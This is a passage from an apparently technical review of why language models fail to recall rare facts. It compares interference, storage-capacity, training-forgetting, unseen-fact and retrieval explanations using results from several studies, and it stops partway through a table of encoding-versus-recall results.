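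Real models can't simply copy the toy design, because they have vectors for tokens and not for every person or film. They have to assemble a subject's vector from several tokens in the early layers, as Geva and colleagues observed. Consistent with this, the mean reciprocal rank for people was only 0.44 at the input. Assembling the vector probably requires tables that look up attributes for a name, and facts about different subjects could interfere in those tables. A language model may well combine both mechanisms, with interference between subjects during the lookup and between attributes during the selection. However, the results for real models are correlations and don't show that the models use the attributes they contain in this way.

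### Frequency inside a commercial model

None of these measurements in real models compares the signals of common and rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues came closer in their study of Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to express each of the model's vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions, and the researchers checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had a direction of their own.

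The chance that a concept had a direction in the dictionary followed an S-curve in the logarithm of the concept's frequency. It reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of directions in use, so larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. After Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by dictionary size, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

The language model was the same in all three cases and only the dictionary changed, so the shift in the threshold comes from the measuring tool. A dictionary with a limited number of entries that gives them to the most common concepts would produce a similar threshold. The strong resemblance to the pattern in factual recall therefore shows how easily limited space can create this pattern, but it is not evidence of a noise floor in Claude.

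A model can recall things for which the dictionary has no direction. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, although the largest dictionary had directions for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether what mattered was a concept's frequency in the model's training data or in the dictionary's, because the two were very similar.

On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on a token in the study, which gives a rough idea of how many concepts compete at once. If K is 300 and a model has 10,000 effective dimensions, the noise is √(300/10,000), or 0.17, for competitors of strength 1. But the true number of competitors could be considerably higher, because the dictionaries were trained to use few directions, and the active ones accounted for as little as 65% of the variation in the model's vectors.

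### What the effective dimensions could be

The theory's predictions depend on how N_eff grows with model size, and this depends on where interference occurs. If parameter count grows as width to the power 2.52, the possibilities are:

| Where facts interfere | N_eff grows as | γ_e |
|---|---|---|
| In a single vector | Width | 0.40 |
| In one table of weights | Width squared | 0.79 |
| Across all tables, with the facts divided among them | Total parameters | 1 |

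The overlaps between tokens belong in the first row, and Nichani and colleagues' results for a single table belong in the second. In their experiments with whole transformers, the number of learned facts grew with total parameters, which supports the third row.

Li found that total parameters predict the recall of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters do, which also counts against the first row. Developers can add experts without making a model wider, so if width alone set the noise floor, the extra experts would not lower it.

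Associative memories suggest why total size might matter. Suppose the model divides N facts evenly among E experts, each able to hold about m·d facts, and the router always sends questions about a fact to the expert that holds it. Only N/E facts then interfere with one another, and the noise is

√((N/E)/(m·d)) = √(N/(E·m·d))

The product E·m·d is proportional to the total number of parameters in the experts, including those that a given token doesn't use. With 27 experts, the noise would be about 5.2 (√27) times lower than if one expert held all the facts. A real router won't divide the facts so neatly. If it sends the same fact to different experts in different contexts, the model has to store the fact several times. This could explain why most mixture-of-experts models in Smith and colleagues' test scored below the formula's prediction for their total size.

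Li's result is stronger evidence against active parameters as the measure of N_eff than against width, because models with more total parameters are often wider too. The comparison also spans companies with different training data. But together with the results on tables of weights, Li's result makes width an unlikely measure of N_eff and favours a γ_e well above 0.40.

A higher γ_e makes the theory harder to test. If N_eff grows in proportion to total parameters, the capacity to keep facts apart grows at the same rate as storage capacity, so we can't tell from model size alone which one limits recall.

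## Could limited storage space produce the same pattern?

A model may fail on rare facts because it never stored them. In the capacity-allocation account, training fills limited space with whatever most improves the model's predictions, and a rare fact improves them too seldom to be worth the space. This can happen even if facts don't interfere with one another. The account predicts a threshold frequency that falls as models grow, and it can produce the same S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues fitted.

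### How many bits a parameter holds

The size of a fact in bits is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to settle it. In Li's example, a founding year between 1500 and 2025 is one of about 500 possibilities, so it takes about 9 bits. Better reasoning can't reduce that number, because nothing else the model knows determines the year.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and found that the models stored about two bits per parameter, a figure that Gu and colleagues build on. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a re-analysis of Bojie Li's benchmark, cite 1.4 bits for mixture-of-experts models and a later estimate of 3.6 bits from a different method. A parameter stored as an 8-bit number can hold at most 8 bits.

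A model that trains only on equally common facts can use all its capacity to store them. Gu and colleagues proved that an ideal learner's error then falls linearly as capacity grows, until the learner has stored every fact. But language models train mostly on text that isn't a list of facts, and learning to predict that text also takes up capacity.

### What a fact is worth

Gu and colleagues compare training to the knapsack problem, in which someone with a bag of fixed size picks the items that are worth the most for the space they take. The bag's size is the model's capacity, M bits. An item's value is the number of bits by which it lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

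Suppose a fact takes H bits to store and a fraction f of all predictions depend on it. A model without the fact incurs H extra bits of loss on each of those predictions, so storing it lowers the average loss by f·H. Dividing by the H bits of space gives f, so a fact's value per bit is its frequency, regardless of its length.

The competing use of the space is ordinary web text. The loss on such text typically falls as a power of capacity:

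L(M) = C + A·M^(−α)

Here C is the part of the loss that no amount of capacity removes, and A and α are constants. The value of one more bit is the slope of this curve:

αA·M^(−(α+1))

An ideal learner stores a fact only if f is greater than this, up to a constant that depends on the mix of data. The threshold frequency is therefore

f* ∝ M^(−(α+1))

A larger model has already learned the patterns that help with most sentences, so an extra bit used for web text is worth less, and storing rarer facts becomes a better use of the space. Gu and colleagues measured an α of 0.283 for their web text, so a model with ten times the capacity should be able to store facts about 19 times rarer. In the signal-to-noise account, f* is also a power of model size, but the exponent is a free parameter, whereas in the storage account a separate measurement fixes it.

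A model can therefore leave out facts even when it has plenty of room for them. Each invented biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which total about 46 bits. A set of 320,000 biographies contains about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of the 140 million or so that a model with 70 million parameters can hold at two bits per parameter. But if the biographies are rare enough in the training data, that space is still better used for web text.

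### Training on biographies and web text

To test this, Gu and colleagues trained Pythia models on mixtures of web text and biographies. Within a mixture, every biography appeared equally often. With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens, models below a critical size memorized almost nothing. Above that size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was lower when biographies made up more of the mixture.

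Accuracy changed in a similar way when they kept the model at 70 million parameters and varied the share of biographies. These are averages over three runs:

| Share of tokens from biographies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, scored near zero when biographies made up 30% or less of its training data and 80% when they made up 40%. Random guessing would score 0.44%. An exact-match score can make a gradual improvement look sudden, but Gu and colleagues found the same kind of transition in the loss, which is a continuous measure.

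Much longer training barely helped at low shares. At a share of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model still had near-zero accuracy after training on 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times.

This result fits poorly with the signal-to-noise account, in which a fact below the noise floor still has a weak signal. The biographies use 200 birth cities. If the noise is Gaussian, a model would pick the right city about 5% of the time with a signal as strong as the noise, and about 2% with a signal half as strong. In a run where the 70-million-parameter model saw each biography roughly 400 times, it named the right city 0.63% of the time, compared with 0.50% for random guessing, so any signal was less than a tenth as strong as the noise.

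But the transition in the table is less sharp than the knapsack theory predicts. Storing all 320,000 biographies takes a tenth of the model's capacity, so an ideal learner would go from knowing none to knowing all of them as their share rose from, say, 28% to 31%. The real model knew only 58% at a share of 45%. Part of the difference comes from unfinished training, since the theory describes a fully trained model. With more training, the model at a share of 30% also reached 40% accuracy. But the training needed to reach that level grew very quickly as the share fell. At 25%, it was at least 2.9 times the amount predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares.

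### Learning more from less data

If frequency per fact is what matters, then throwing away some of the facts and repeating the rest more often should help. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million biographies. They kept the share of biographies at 20% of the training tokens and removed some of the people at random:

| Biographies kept | Reported accuracy | Approximate accuracy on those kept |
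|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% | 70% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% | 74% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% | 93% |

The last column assumes that the reported accuracy counts all 1.28 million people, including those whose biographies the researchers removed. The bottom row suggests it does, because 23.5% is just under the quarter of people whose biographies remained. Discarding almost half the data therefore took the model from recalling practically none of the original facts to recalling about 40% of them.

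The signal-to-noise account also predicts an improvement, since each remaining fact becomes more frequent and has fewer competitors, but it doesn't easily explain why the improvement is so sudden. Going from 720,000 biographies to 800,000 makes each one only 10% rarer, but accuracy on birth cities falls from about 76% of those kept to less than 2%. With 200 cities and Gaussian noise, the signal-to-noise ratio would have to fall from about 3.5 to 0.4. The extra competitors account for very little of that, so the signal would have to grow as roughly the 19th power of frequency, while estimates of this exponent, β_s, from citation counts and training documents range from 0.15 to 1.43.

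These are single runs, because Gu and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat every experiment with different random seeds. Each run also stopped after 32 billion tokens, and the model trained on 800,000 biographies might have begun to learn them with more training. Even so, the jump is much easier to explain with a threshold for storing facts than with a signal that fades gradually.

The strategy also worked on real biographies. Gu and colleagues collected the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 people's Wikipedia pages and had a language model paraphrase each one ten times. They then continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture in which these texts made up 10% of the tokens. Removing half the people quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned. Adding very short versions of the same facts, which raised their frequency without taking up more of the mixture, increased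 that number by up to 20 times.

### The threshold in models of different sizes

Gu and colleagues measured the exponent directly in another experiment. They divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law, and mixed them into web text so that they made up 1% of the training data. For each model size, they went from the most common group to the rarest and recorded the frequency of the first group on which accuracy fell below 80%.

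The threshold fell as model size to the power −1.152, compared with a prediction of −1.283. A tenfold larger model therefore learned facts about 14 times rarer, where the theory predicted 19. That is a good result for a prediction based only on the loss on web text. It is also the best evidence that web text determines how much a fact must reduce the loss, per unit of capacity, for the model to store it. If the two exponents had been unrelated, the knapsack theory would have been wrong.

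For real facts, Gu and colleagues estimated how popular a subject had to be for a model to reach 60% accuracy on PopQA, the questions that Mallen and colleagues sorted by Wikipedia page views. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales as models grew, but the slope differed between families. A line fitted to 30 models from these families and Llama 3 also predicted the thresholds of the OLMo models well.

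This check supports a power law but not a particular explanation for it. Page views are only a stand-in for frequency, and nobody measured α for the companies' training data, so there is no predicted slope to compare with the line's. The line is also imprecise. Gu and colleagues used it to estimate that GPT-4 has 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

### Li's benchmark

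Li extends the storage argument to much larger models, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Li reasons that storing a given number of facts takes a minimum number of parameters, so a model's score on a test of facts shows roughly how large it must be. Li's benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, ranging from the capital of Norway to the country where Tadekho Hill is (Canada). GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one example of their work. The rest are mainly handwritten.

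The gain of about 16 percentage points per tenfold increase in size comes largely from how Li built the tiers. By design, the smallest reference model, with 0.5 billion parameters, can answer only the first tier, while one with a trillion parameters can answer the first five. That alone makes the score rise from one seventh to five sevenths over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or by about 17 points per tenfold increase. The design doesn't explain why 93 open models from 19 companies lie so close to a straight line (R² = 0.910).

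The benchmark has also changed since its first version. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the original code replaced negative tier scores with zero, contrary to the paper's description. Correcting this lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and called the work "an early-stage study". The figure of 0.910 comes from the revised version, which no longer penalizes wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions.

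Li's finding that factual knowledge in models of a given size has not increased over time still held after all of these corrections. If the amount of knowledge per parameter had doubled every 3.5 months, as some researchers have found for other abilities, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. They rose by 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis on the first version with separate terms for each company and model family, and again without the open reference models. The trend was always within 0.4 points a month of zero.

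A fixed number of bits per parameter would explain this more easily than the simplest signal-to-noise account, in which the noise floor depends only on model size. Developers have trained newer models on far more text, so if a fact's signal grew with the number of times it appeared in training, small models should have improved. But if the competing concepts get stronger at the same rate, more training leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged, and the signal-to-noise account can also explain the lack of improvement.

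### From sharp thresholds to a smooth curve

Li describes accuracy in each tier i with a logistic curve:

Tᵢ(N) = Lᵢ / (1 + e^(−kᵢ(log N − mᵢ)))

N is the number of parameters, Lᵢ the highest accuracy the tier can reach, kᵢ the steepness of the curve, and mᵢ the logarithm of the size at which accuracy reaches half its maximum. Li states this formula without deriving it. The storage argument implies a more abrupt change, because under it a model memorizes the facts above its cutoff frequency and none of those below.

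The smooth curve can come from averaging. Suppose each fact in a topic has its own critical model size, and that smaller models never recall it while larger ones always do. The share of facts that a model of size P recalls is then the share whose critical size is below P. If the logarithms of the critical sizes follow a logistic distribution (a bell shape with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian) with centre μ and width w, this share is exactly

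σ((log₁₀P − μ)/w)

This has the same form as Smith and colleagues' formula but involves no noise or partly recalled facts. Their size slope of 1.48 corresponds to a width of 1/1.48, or 0.68. On a topic where a model with 50 billion parameters recalls half the facts, one with 5 billion would recall 19% of them, one with 500 billion 81%, and one with 5 trillion 95%.

Limited storage can produce this pattern only if the facts in a topic differ a lot in frequency. Recall rises from 19% to 81% over a hundredfold increase in model size, which lowers the threshold frequency about 370-fold if the exponent is 1.283. Zipf's law easily allows such a range. With a Zipf exponent of 1.23, the tenth most common concept is about 370 times as frequent as roughly the 1,200th.

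The capacity-allocation account can also reproduce the effect of publication count. In the fitted formula, ten times as many publications have the same effect as doubling the model's size. Under the account, a fact must be about 2.5 times as frequent for its critical size to halve. The two agree if a fact's frequency grows as publication count raised to the power δ = 0.40, which is a reasonable value because Smith and colleagues assumed only that δ is below 1. The citation counts of recalled papers fit less well, because they fell far more slowly as model size increased than the threshold frequency should if citations track frequency.

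The earlier quantization model of Michaud and colleagues also explains smooth improvement as the combined effect of learning separate units, called quanta. Smith and colleagues report that the frequencies of quanta in a Pythia model followed Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1.24, which they call "strikingly close" to their own estimate of 1.23 for scholarly concepts.

The agreement fits the storage account at least as well. Suppose all text consisted of units of equal size, with Zipf exponent z, and a model stored the K most common ones. The missing units would add a loss proportional to K^(−(z−1)), so α would be z − 1. The rarest stored unit would have a frequency proportional to K^(−z), which equals K^(−(α+1)), the threshold Gu and colleagues derived. A Zipf exponent of 1.24 would give an α of 0.24, not far from the 0.283 they measured on web text.

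A smooth curve for a whole topic therefore can't show whether individual facts have sharp thresholds or gradual ones. Smith and colleagues describe the transition in their data as "gradual rather than binary", but each reference contains several facts, so it could be partly correct even if every fact had a sharp threshold. Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to blur like this whenever a dataset mixes different types of knowledge. The thresholds are clearer in their biographies because every fact in a mixture had the same frequency.

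### Is interference just a storage limit?

A defender of the signal-to-noise account could reply that a storage limit takes effect through interference. A network doesn't keep its facts in separate slots, so storing a new fact changes weights that already hold others and interferes with them. In the associative memories that Nichani and colleagues studied, a table with d² weights can hold up to about d² facts before interference causes errors, which is a fixed number of facts per parameter. The limit of two bits per parameter could be the same kind of limit, measured in bits instead of facts.

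Smith and colleagues' wording is compatible with this. They describe confabulation as a result of compressing unevenly distributed knowledge into "finite representational capacity", and they cite the estimate of two bits per parameter as background, without treating it as a rival explanation.

The reply gives a good reason why space is limited, but it doesn't show how a model divides that space. In the associative memories of Cabannes and colleagues, leaving out rare facts worked better even though interference was the only limit. A model could therefore have interference and still not store rare facts at all.

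The near-chance scores on biographies suggest that small models do leave them out, but don't show that a shortage of space is the reason. The knapsack theory describes the best way to divide a model's capacity, but not how training, which adjusts the weights one batch at a time, would find it. The 70-million-parameter model had room for all the biographies and was trained on each one about 3,000 times, so something about the training may have kept it from learning them.

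## Could rare facts fail to be learned during training?

A rare fact appears only occasionally in training, and every batch in between changes the same weights. In the overwriting account, these changes erase what the model learned about the fact before the fact appears again. This could explain why Gu and colleagues' model failed to learn biographies that appeared about 3,000 times during training. In that run, appearances of the same biography were about 170 million tokens apart.

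Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give a detailed version of this account in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They worked it out for a small network, then tested it on language models they trained from scratch.

### Which features a network keeps

The small network learns 32 regression tasks at once. In each task, it has to compute an answer from several features of a long random input, and some features matter more than others. The tasks share one layer of N neurons, but each has its own output weights.

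Suppose task k makes up a share πₖ of the examples, and its j-th feature has strength λₖⱼ, which is the error that results from ignoring that feature. Huang and colleagues proved that the error is lowest when the network keeps the N features with the largest

uₖⱼ = πₖ · λₖⱼ

They call this product of frequency and strength the feature's utility.

If the frequencies are proportional to 1/k and the strengths to 1/j², for example, the second feature of the most common task has the same utility as the first feature of the fourth task. The network needs about 45 neurons to have room for any feature of the 32nd task, because weaker features of the common tasks come first.

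This is close to the knapsack argument, with neurons in place of bits. If every fact has a single feature of the same strength, frequency alone determines which facts the network keeps. With a Zipf exponent of 1.23, a network ten times as wide keeps facts about 17 times rarer. Huang and colleagues also trained networks on tasks with one equally strong feature each, and a network with N neurons learned almost exactly the N most common tasks.

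### Learned and then lost

The ranking by utility gives the best final result, but it doesn't explain how training gets there. Each task changes the shared neurons through its gradient, the direction and size of the weight change that would most quickly reduce its error. Huang and colleagues showed that the combined gradient of the common tasks is at most

2√(λ₁ · δ)

where δ is the part of the common tasks that the network still gets wrong and λ₁ is the highest utility among their features. Reducing δ by a factor of 100 lowers this limit by a factor of ten. A wide network can learn the common tasks almost completely, after which they hardly change its weights. A narrow one never has enough neurons for them, so they keep changing the weights for as long as training lasts.

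A rare feature can keep a neuron only if its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature that would otherwise occupy the neuron. The critical width is the smallest width at which this is true. Below that width, an example of the rare task moves a neuron towards the rare feature, but later examples of the common tasks move the neuron back.

The simplest case has one neuron and two tasks. If a rare example has tilted the neuron by a small angle θ₀ towards the rare task, the tilt that remains after G common examples is

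θ_G ≈ θ₀ · e^(−2ηG)

where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, about 14% of the tilt remains after 100 common examples and less than 0.1% after 350.

Longer training doesn't help a network that is too narrow. When Huang and colleagues extended their runs from 100,000 steps to a million, the error on tasks the networks hadn't learned stayed about the same as the error from always guessing the average answer.

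So far, the overwriting and capacity-allocation accounts both predict that the network will end up without the features with the lowest utility. To isolate forgetting, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then put all the missed examples into a single batch. This changed neither the task's total frequency nor the best set of features to keep. But the longer the gap, the less of the rare task the network had learned by the end, especially if the task was narrow.

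Part of this difference may come from the training method rather than from forgetting. The method limits how far a single batch can move the weights, so one batch full of rare examples probably has less effect than the same examples spread over many batches. However, Huang and colleagues also tracked the networks between these batches and found that narrow networks learned some of the rare task each time but lost nearly all of it before the next batch, while wide ones kept enough to build on.

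### Rare tasks in language models

The test on language models used OLMo, an open family of models with public training data and code. Models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters were trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, in about 50,000 batches.

The researchers inserted examples of two invented tasks into this text. They picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model sees two of these tokens and has to predict a third token that indicates whether the first token's number is smaller. In the modular addition task, it has to predict the token for the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. They kept half of each task's 10,000 possible examples for testing, so a model could do well on the test only by learning the rule.

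The frequency of the examples ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or from roughly a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a full run includes only about 5,000 examples, roughly one for each training pair.

Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. On the comparison task, at frequencies between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models of all sizes had about the same task loss once they had reached the same loss on ordinary text. At one example per batch (2.4 × 10⁻⁷), the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, each at a different level. This fits the idea that a task must appear above some threshold frequency to be learned, and that the threshold is lower for larger models.

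Gaps between exposures mattered here too. When Huang and colleagues inserted N examples every N batches, with N up to 100, the loss on the comparison task was almost the same for small values of N but higher for large ones.

They also measured how much ordinary text interferes with the comparison task. For the neurons most involved in it, they calculated the overlap between the gradient from unrelated text and the gradient that would most improve performance on the task, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The overlap was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the billion-parameter model.

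The drop in gradient overlap is large, but it is only indirect evidence of overwriting. Some decrease is expected because gradients in a wider model have more dimensions, and random directions then overlap less. Positive overlap also isn't harmful in itself, since a change that follows both gradients improves performance on the task. The more likely cause of forgetting is the variation between batches, which was much greater in the small model.

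This kind of interference occurs during learning, whereas in Smith and colleagues' theory it occurs at readout. A fact below their noise floor is still in the weights, so a method that reduced the noise could recover it, but not if training had overwritten the fact. Both problems could still arise because facts share weights, which can make them interfere with each other during both learning and recall. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the forgetting of facts during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, to overlap between similar entities.

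The inserted items were also tasks, not facts. Every comparison example provides information about the same hidden order of 100 tokens, so learning from one example helps with the others, whereas learning other people's birthdays doesn't help a model learn a particular person's. The OLMo results therefore show that small models can fail to learn rare rules, but the thresholds for facts could be quite different. Huang and colleagues say their account complements explanations based on what a model can represent or how efficiently it uses data.

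### Forgetting between exposures

An earlier experiment measured forgetting with invented facts. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues resumed the training of partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They inserted passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars, either once or ten times at intervals of 100 steps.

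Each time a model was trained on a passage, the probability it assigned to the passage's facts jumped and then declined. Some of each gain remained at the next exposure, so the gains accumulated. Each exposure produced a larger gain in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but further pretraining didn't make the gains larger. The models forgot faster when the passage was repeated word for word than when it was paraphrased. They also forgot faster when Chang and colleagues reduced the batch size from 2,048 to 128.

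The share of the gain that remained fell by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in the number of steps. Extending this trend gives the number of steps after which none of the gain would remain. Chang and colleagues call this number the learnability threshold and suggest that a model cannot learn a fact whose appearances are further apart than this, however long training lasts.

The threshold beyond which facts would stay unlearned depends heavily on the shape of the forgetting curve. Forgetting is described as a power law, but a true power law never reaches zero, so every exposure to a fact would leave some learning for the next one to add to. The threshold was estimated by extrapolation, with no test of whether facts beyond it stay unlearned.

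A simple model in *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) has a soft threshold instead. At every step, a fact's strength w shrinks by a fraction d. The fact appears with probability p at each step, and each appearance closes a fraction η of the gap between w and its maximum. The average strength settles where gains and losses balance:

w/w_max = 1 / (1 + d/((1 − d)ηp))

If d is 0.0001 and η is 0.1, a fact reaches half its maximum strength when it appears about once every thousand steps.

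This is exactly a logistic curve in the logarithm of frequency, so overwriting can produce the S-shape too. Overwriting also explains how signal strength depends on frequency, which Smith and colleagues had to assume. For facts well below the threshold, strength is proportional to frequency (β_s = 1), and for facts well above it, frequency makes hardly any difference. Because the balance doesn't depend on how long training lasts, it could explain why small models haven't learned more facts as developers have trained them on more text.

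The formula rises too steeply with frequency to describe recall directly. A thousandfold increase in frequency multiplies the ratio of w to the remaining gap by a thousand, but in Kandpal and colleagues' data it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.7. Averaging over facts with different thresholds would flatten the curve, but nobody has measured whether this would be enough to match the data.

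Newer studies of real facts, however, found that models can forget even common facts. *LMEnt* (2025) trained models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia, recorded when each pair of entities appeared together, and tested the largest model every 20,000 steps. Between tests, that model forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that appeared one to ten times. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studied further training of existing models. Recall of facts about common entities rose and fell repeatedly, while recall of facts about rare entities showed only small, brief gains.

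A model learns more of the common facts, so it has more of them to forget. Their frequent loss is therefore weak evidence that something besides rarity matters. The *LMEnt* model learned the most facts at the end of training, when the learning rate was lowest. The researchers concluded that learning didn't follow the learning rate, but smaller updates should also overwrite less, and Chang and colleagues did find slower forgetting at lower learning rates.

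Lu and Zhang (2026) give more controlled evidence that noise during training hurts rare facts in *What the Loss Curve Misses*. They trained small models on invented biographies that appeared between 1 and 256 times. When the biographies were mixed into web text, the models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. Models trained with 4-bit arithmetic, which adds rounding errors, needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although their loss on web text was only 2% higher.

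In runs on biographies alone, adding random noise to the gradients had a similar effect, even though the noise averaged to zero. About two thirds of the harm came from a lower signal-to-noise ratio in the weight updates. This part lasted until the end of training, and a higher learning rate didn't remove it. So a signal-to-noise effect on rare facts does occur entirely during learning. But Lu and Zhang added the noise artificially, and no one has yet shown that gradients from common text have the same effect.

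Forgetting also depends on spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, far more than usual for its size. When they trained it on Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English. Larger models with the same initial loss forgot less. Mixing in old text, or text the model had generated, prevented forgetting more effectively than increasing the model's size. Ordinary pretraining similarly repeats common knowledge all the time, but it repeats rare facts much less often.

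A lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation, though. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained small image classifiers on randomly labelled pictures before the real task. These classifiers had enough capacity for the real task but ended up worse at it than classifiers of the same size trained on it from the start. Wider classifiers were almost unaffected. The earlier data interfered with later learning, which is the reverse of overwriting, but the result confirms that a small network can fail to learn something it has room for.

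Even when recall drops, the model may not have lost the fact. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a language model's recall of old facts collapsed while it was learning about invented people, then recovered even though none of the old facts was repeated. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models that could no longer answer questions about a fact often still gave the sentence stating it a higher probability than they had before learning it. Chang and colleagues tracked probabilities rather than answers, so this objection applies less to their results.

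### Facts seen only once

Some errors can occur without interference, limited space or forgetting, because the training data never contained the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this to derive a minimum error rate for models of any size.

The argument builds on a statistical estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If 20% of the items in a large sample appear only once, about 20% of future draws will be items that the sample doesn't contain. Suppose 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training data concern people whose birthday is mentioned only once. If new questions about birthdays follow the same distribution, about 20% of them will concern people whose birthday is not in the data. A model that guesses will almost always get these wrong.

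Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 19% for a billion training examples and 8% for a million. For ten thousand, the formula gives a negative number, so it doesn't guarantee any errors.

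The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that knowing some answers gives no clue to the others. It also assumes that the training data contain no errors and that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect the model to make more errors if the last two assumptions don't hold.

Calibration is the condition that matters most in practice. "I don't know" never counts as an error, so a model that always gives this answer has an error rate of zero. But it is badly calibrated, because it gives the answer far more often than the answer appears in the training data. Its δ is therefore large, and the guarantee no longer applies. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can increase δ, so Kalai and colleagues consider such errors inevitable only for base models, which have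 had no training beyond pretraining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that errors persist after later training because of how benchmarks are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy on those nine. This explains why a model invents an answer when it lacks a fact, but not why it lacks the fact.

Kalai and Vempala made an earlier version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't include questions or the option to abstain. Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on simple word-sequence models in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). The rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50% as the share of facts seen once went from 0% to 100%. Making the models less calibrated, by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training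 examples, halved the rate in some cases.

The argument uses once-seen facts only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data. It does not claim that models get the once-seen facts wrong. *Innovation* (2026) restates the original result as a claim that a calibrated model's rate of false statements is roughly the probability of meeting an unseen fact. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get very close to the minimum error rate, which leaves almost no errors on facts in its training data.

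The minimum therefore can't explain why BLOOM did so much worse on questions with few relevant training documents than on those with many, or why larger models recall more facts when trained on the same data. Kalai and colleagues treat errors due to a model's own limitations as a separate category, "poor models", and their theory doesn't predict how these errors depend on the model's size or a fact's frequency.

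It also has little bearing on the references that Smith and colleagues tested. They asked for any ten relevant works on a topic, so on most topics a model could have avoided errors by citing only works it had learned, even though others were missing from its training data.

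## Are rare facts stored but hard to retrieve?

A model can also miss a fact it has learned. In the access account, the weights contain the rare fact, but an ordinary question doesn't get the model to recall it. The main evidence comes from Calderon and Yona, who tested 13 Google and OpenAI models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

### Encoding and knowledge

Each fact links a subject to an object that comes later in the article. For example, the band Love and Money (the subject) had a bassist called Bobby Paterson (the object). A direct question asks for the bassist, and a reverse question asks for the band.

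Calderon and Yona test whether a model encodes a fact by showing it the article up to the object, usually about 100 words, and having it complete the sentence. In a second version, a question replaces the unfinished sentence. They test whether the model knows the fact by asking two direct and two reverse questions without the article. In each pair, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other sounds more natural.

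The model answers every question eight times. With c correct and i incorrect answers, its grade is

g = c/(c + i)

and it passes if g is above 0.5. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two tests with the article, and knows it if it passes all four questions without the article. The encoding tests don't allow thinking, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. Calderon and Yona tested knowledge both with and without it.

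These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts:

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
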